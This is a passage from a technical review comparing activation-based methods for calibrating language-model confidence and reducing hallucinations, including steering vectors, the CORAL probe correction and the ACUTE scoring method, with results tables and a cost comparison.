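Li and colleagues also tried ordinary steering with a difference-of-means vector, which corrected only 0.1% of Qwen's wrong answers and 0.5% of Gemma's. This is a weak test of steering. The vector had a length of 1 and a multiplier of at most 8, which may be tiny compared with the activation. It did no damage to right answers, which suggests that it hardly affected the model. It also came from the difference between wrong answers marked "yes" and wrong answers marked "no", and Qwen gave very few wrong answers marked "no". A fairer comparison would use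 longer vectors and apply them only when the probe flags an answer.

As with the two-stage method, the table has no row for the probe alone. The intervention acts only when the probe's output is at least 0.5, so the probe must have flagged at least 82.2% of Qwen's wrong answers and at least 10.8% of its right ones. A program that printed "no" for every flagged answer would correct at least as many wrong answers, though it might also damage more right ones. Whether the trained heads improve on the probe's decisions depends on how many right answers the probe flagged.

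### Steering the wording to reduce hallucinations

Most people judge a model's confidence from its wording, such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", rather than asking for a number. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* describes a method for steering this wording. A second language model scores how much doubt each answer expresses. The steering vector is the average activation for questions the model answers with a lot of doubt, minus the average for questions it answers with little.

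The target comes from the model's consistency rather than from a correctness probe. The researchers sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of probability in group $k$. $H$ is 0 if all the answers agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. The researchers rescale $H$ to run from 0 to 1, subtract the doubt expressed in the wording, and use the difference as the steering strength. For example, if the rescaled $H$ is 0.8 and the expressed doubt is 0.3, the strength is 0.5. If the expressed doubt is greater than the rescaled $H$, the strength is zero, so the method can add doubt but never remove it. The method steers only when a separate classifier predicts a hallucination.

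The table shows the percentage of questions with each outcome before and after steering, averaged over three sets of factual questions. Before steering, the model almost never hedged its wrong answers, so the first two columns have the same starting value.

| Model | Wrong and confident | Wrong, hedged or not | Right | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
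| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Confident errors fell by about a fifth to two fifths, and right answers fell slightly. The researchers wanted models to express degrees of doubt instead of refusing, but refusals account for much of the improvement. In the smaller Llama model, confident errors fell by 10.1 points, of which 3.4 came from answers that stayed wrong but became hedged and nearly all the rest came from refusals. Hedging accounted for the larger part of the drop in Qwen and in the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

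Random vectors also reduced confident errors, so part of the effect is not specific to uncertainty. On TriviaQA, random vectors reduced the smaller Llama's confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, and the uncertainty vector reduced them to 19.0%. The uncertainty vector had a clearer advantage on the other two datasets. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, it reduced confident errors from 40.2% to 26.2%, while random vectors reduced them to 35.2%.

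Sampling and comparing several answers takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained probes to predict both kinds of uncertainty from the last token of the question. Steering with these predictions reduced confident errors from 40.2% to 28.5% on NQ-Open but only from 23.3% to 22.3% on TriviaQA. Both the sampling and probe versions are likely to miss an error that the model repeats every time, because consistent answers have low entropy.

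### Correcting answer probabilities

On a multiple-choice test, a probe can correct the model's probabilities directly. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, call their method steering, but it leaves the activations unchanged. For each option $j$, a probe predicts the difference between the ideal probability and the one the model assigned:

$$r_j = y_j - p_j$$

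where $y_j$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. CORAL shifts the predictions so that they sum to zero, adds them to the model's probabilities, replaces any negative result with zero and rescales the total to 1.

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10 to four options, and the probe's corrections are −0.20, +0.25, −0.03 and −0.02. The new probabilities are 0.30, 0.55, 0.07 and 0.08, so the answer changes from the first option to the second. CORAL can therefore improve accuracy as well as calibration. Temperature scaling can't improve accuracy because it never changes which option ranks first.

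The probe is a neural network with four hidden layers, but the choice matters little, since linear probes did slightly better than networks with one to three layers. Across three models with about 7 billion parameters and three tests, accuracy rose by a relative 10% on average, and ECE fell by about half. For Mistral on MMLU, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.2% and ECE fell from 18.5 to 3.3 points. On RACE, a reading comprehension test, Mistral's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 74.9%, while its ECE, already low at 3.2 points, barely changed.

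The gains also appeared on four tests that the researchers had not used for training. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, Mistral's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 73.5%. On multiple-choice mathematics, accuracy rose by less than a point, but ECE fell from 20.2 to 3.2 points.

Some of the largest accuracy gains may partly reflect a weak baseline. When a model scores each option by the probability of its text, unusual wording can count against a correct option, and a probe can learn to compensate. The calibration results would be more informative if compared with temperature scaling fitted on the same labelled questions. CORAL wasn't always the best calibrated method. On CommonsenseQA with Qwen, it had an ECE of 10.3 points, compared with 7.1 for a method that measures how stable activations are under small disturbances.

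### Reporting a separate score

The simplest approach attaches a score to each answer without changing the model or its output. ActCab, the 2024 method described earlier, did this with a linear layer. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to tool calls, in which a model writes a command for another program, and to summaries of scientific papers. One version compresses each layer's activations to 20 numbers and passes these, along with the answer's token probability, to a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest did only slightly better than logistic regression in early experiments.

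Subramani and colleagues wanted a measure that would not reward a constant estimate. Suppose a user accepts an answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold $u$, which is higher for riskier tasks. Accepting a right answer earns $1-u$ and rejecting a wrong one earns $u$. Their measure, EURO, divides the total by what a perfect score would earn:

$$\text{EURO}(u) = \frac{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right, accepted}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong, rejected}}}{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

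If half of 100 answers are right and every one gets 50% confidence, a user with a threshold of 0.8 rejects them all and earns 40 of a possible 50 points, for a EURO of 0.8. Averaged over all thresholds, this constant estimate scores 0.75, even though its ECE is zero. Because a constant estimate can already score 0.75, the difference between 0.78 and 0.88 is larger than it looks.

The table gives averages over six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In each cell, the first figure is smoothed ECE in percentage points, and the second is EURO averaged over all thresholds. The middle column shows results for a method that rescales token probabilities using labelled examples.

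| Task | Token probability | Rescaled token probability | ACUTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 17, 0.72 | 7, 0.79 | 8, 0.81 |
| Tool calls | 22, 0.53 | 2, 0.78 | 6, 0.88 |
| Summaries | 15, 0.66 | 8, 0.77 | 9, 0.78 |

Rescaling did at least as well on calibration, but it tended to push every estimate toward the average accuracy. The activations helped most on tool calls, where they made it easier to decide which calls to accept. They added almost nothing on summaries, where the labels were also crude because a summary counted as right if its wording overlapped enough with a reference.

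ACUTE needs little training data. On tool calls by Gemma 3 12B, versions trained on 25 examples did better than rescaling methods trained on 1,000.

MICE, an earlier method, is based on the idea that an answer that forms gradually over the model's layers should be more trustworthy than one that appears suddenly at the end (Subramani, 2026, *Harnessing the Latent Space*). It uses the logit lens to produce an answer from each layer, measures how similar each is to the final answer, and gives these similarities to a classifier. MICE was more useful than rescaled token probabilities for deciding whether to accept or reject tool calls, but it only matched them on tools missing from its training data. Unlike ACUTE, it also needs a second language model to compare the answers.

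### Cost and access

These results come from different models, tasks and measures, so they don't establish which method is most accurate. The costs are easier to compare.

| Method | Training data | Extra work for each new question | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage steering (Miao and Ungar) | Questions with 50 graded answers each | 50 steered ratings | The stated number |
| Head intervention (Li and colleagues) | 5,000 problems with one graded answer each | A probe score and changes to 32 or 128 heads | A yes-or-no label |
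| Uncertainty steering (*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*) | Answers scored for doubt, and graded answers for the classifier | Several sampled answers and a second model, or two probe scores | The wording, and whether the model answers |
| CORAL (Miao and colleagues) | 8,400 to 10,000 questions, and up to five hours on one GPU | One run of the model for each option | The option probabilities, and sometimes the answer |
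| ACUTE (Subramani and colleagues) | As few as 25 graded tool calls | Less than a ten-thousandth of a second | Nothing in the model's output |

The figure for ACUTE covers only the classifier, because the model computes the activations anyway while it writes the answer. In the test that produced this figure, the model took almost 16 seconds to write the answer.

All five methods need the model's activations, and the first three also change them while the model runs. Subramani and colleagues point out that developers always have access to their own models, so a company could add such a score to a commercial product. A customer who sees only text can ask the model for its confidence or sample it several times, then rescale the results using answers they have checked.

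On current evidence, a calibrated probe is the better choice for a developer who only wants an accurate number next to each answer. It doesn't need steered ratings, and neither two-stage steering nor head intervention has been shown to outperform the probe it uses.
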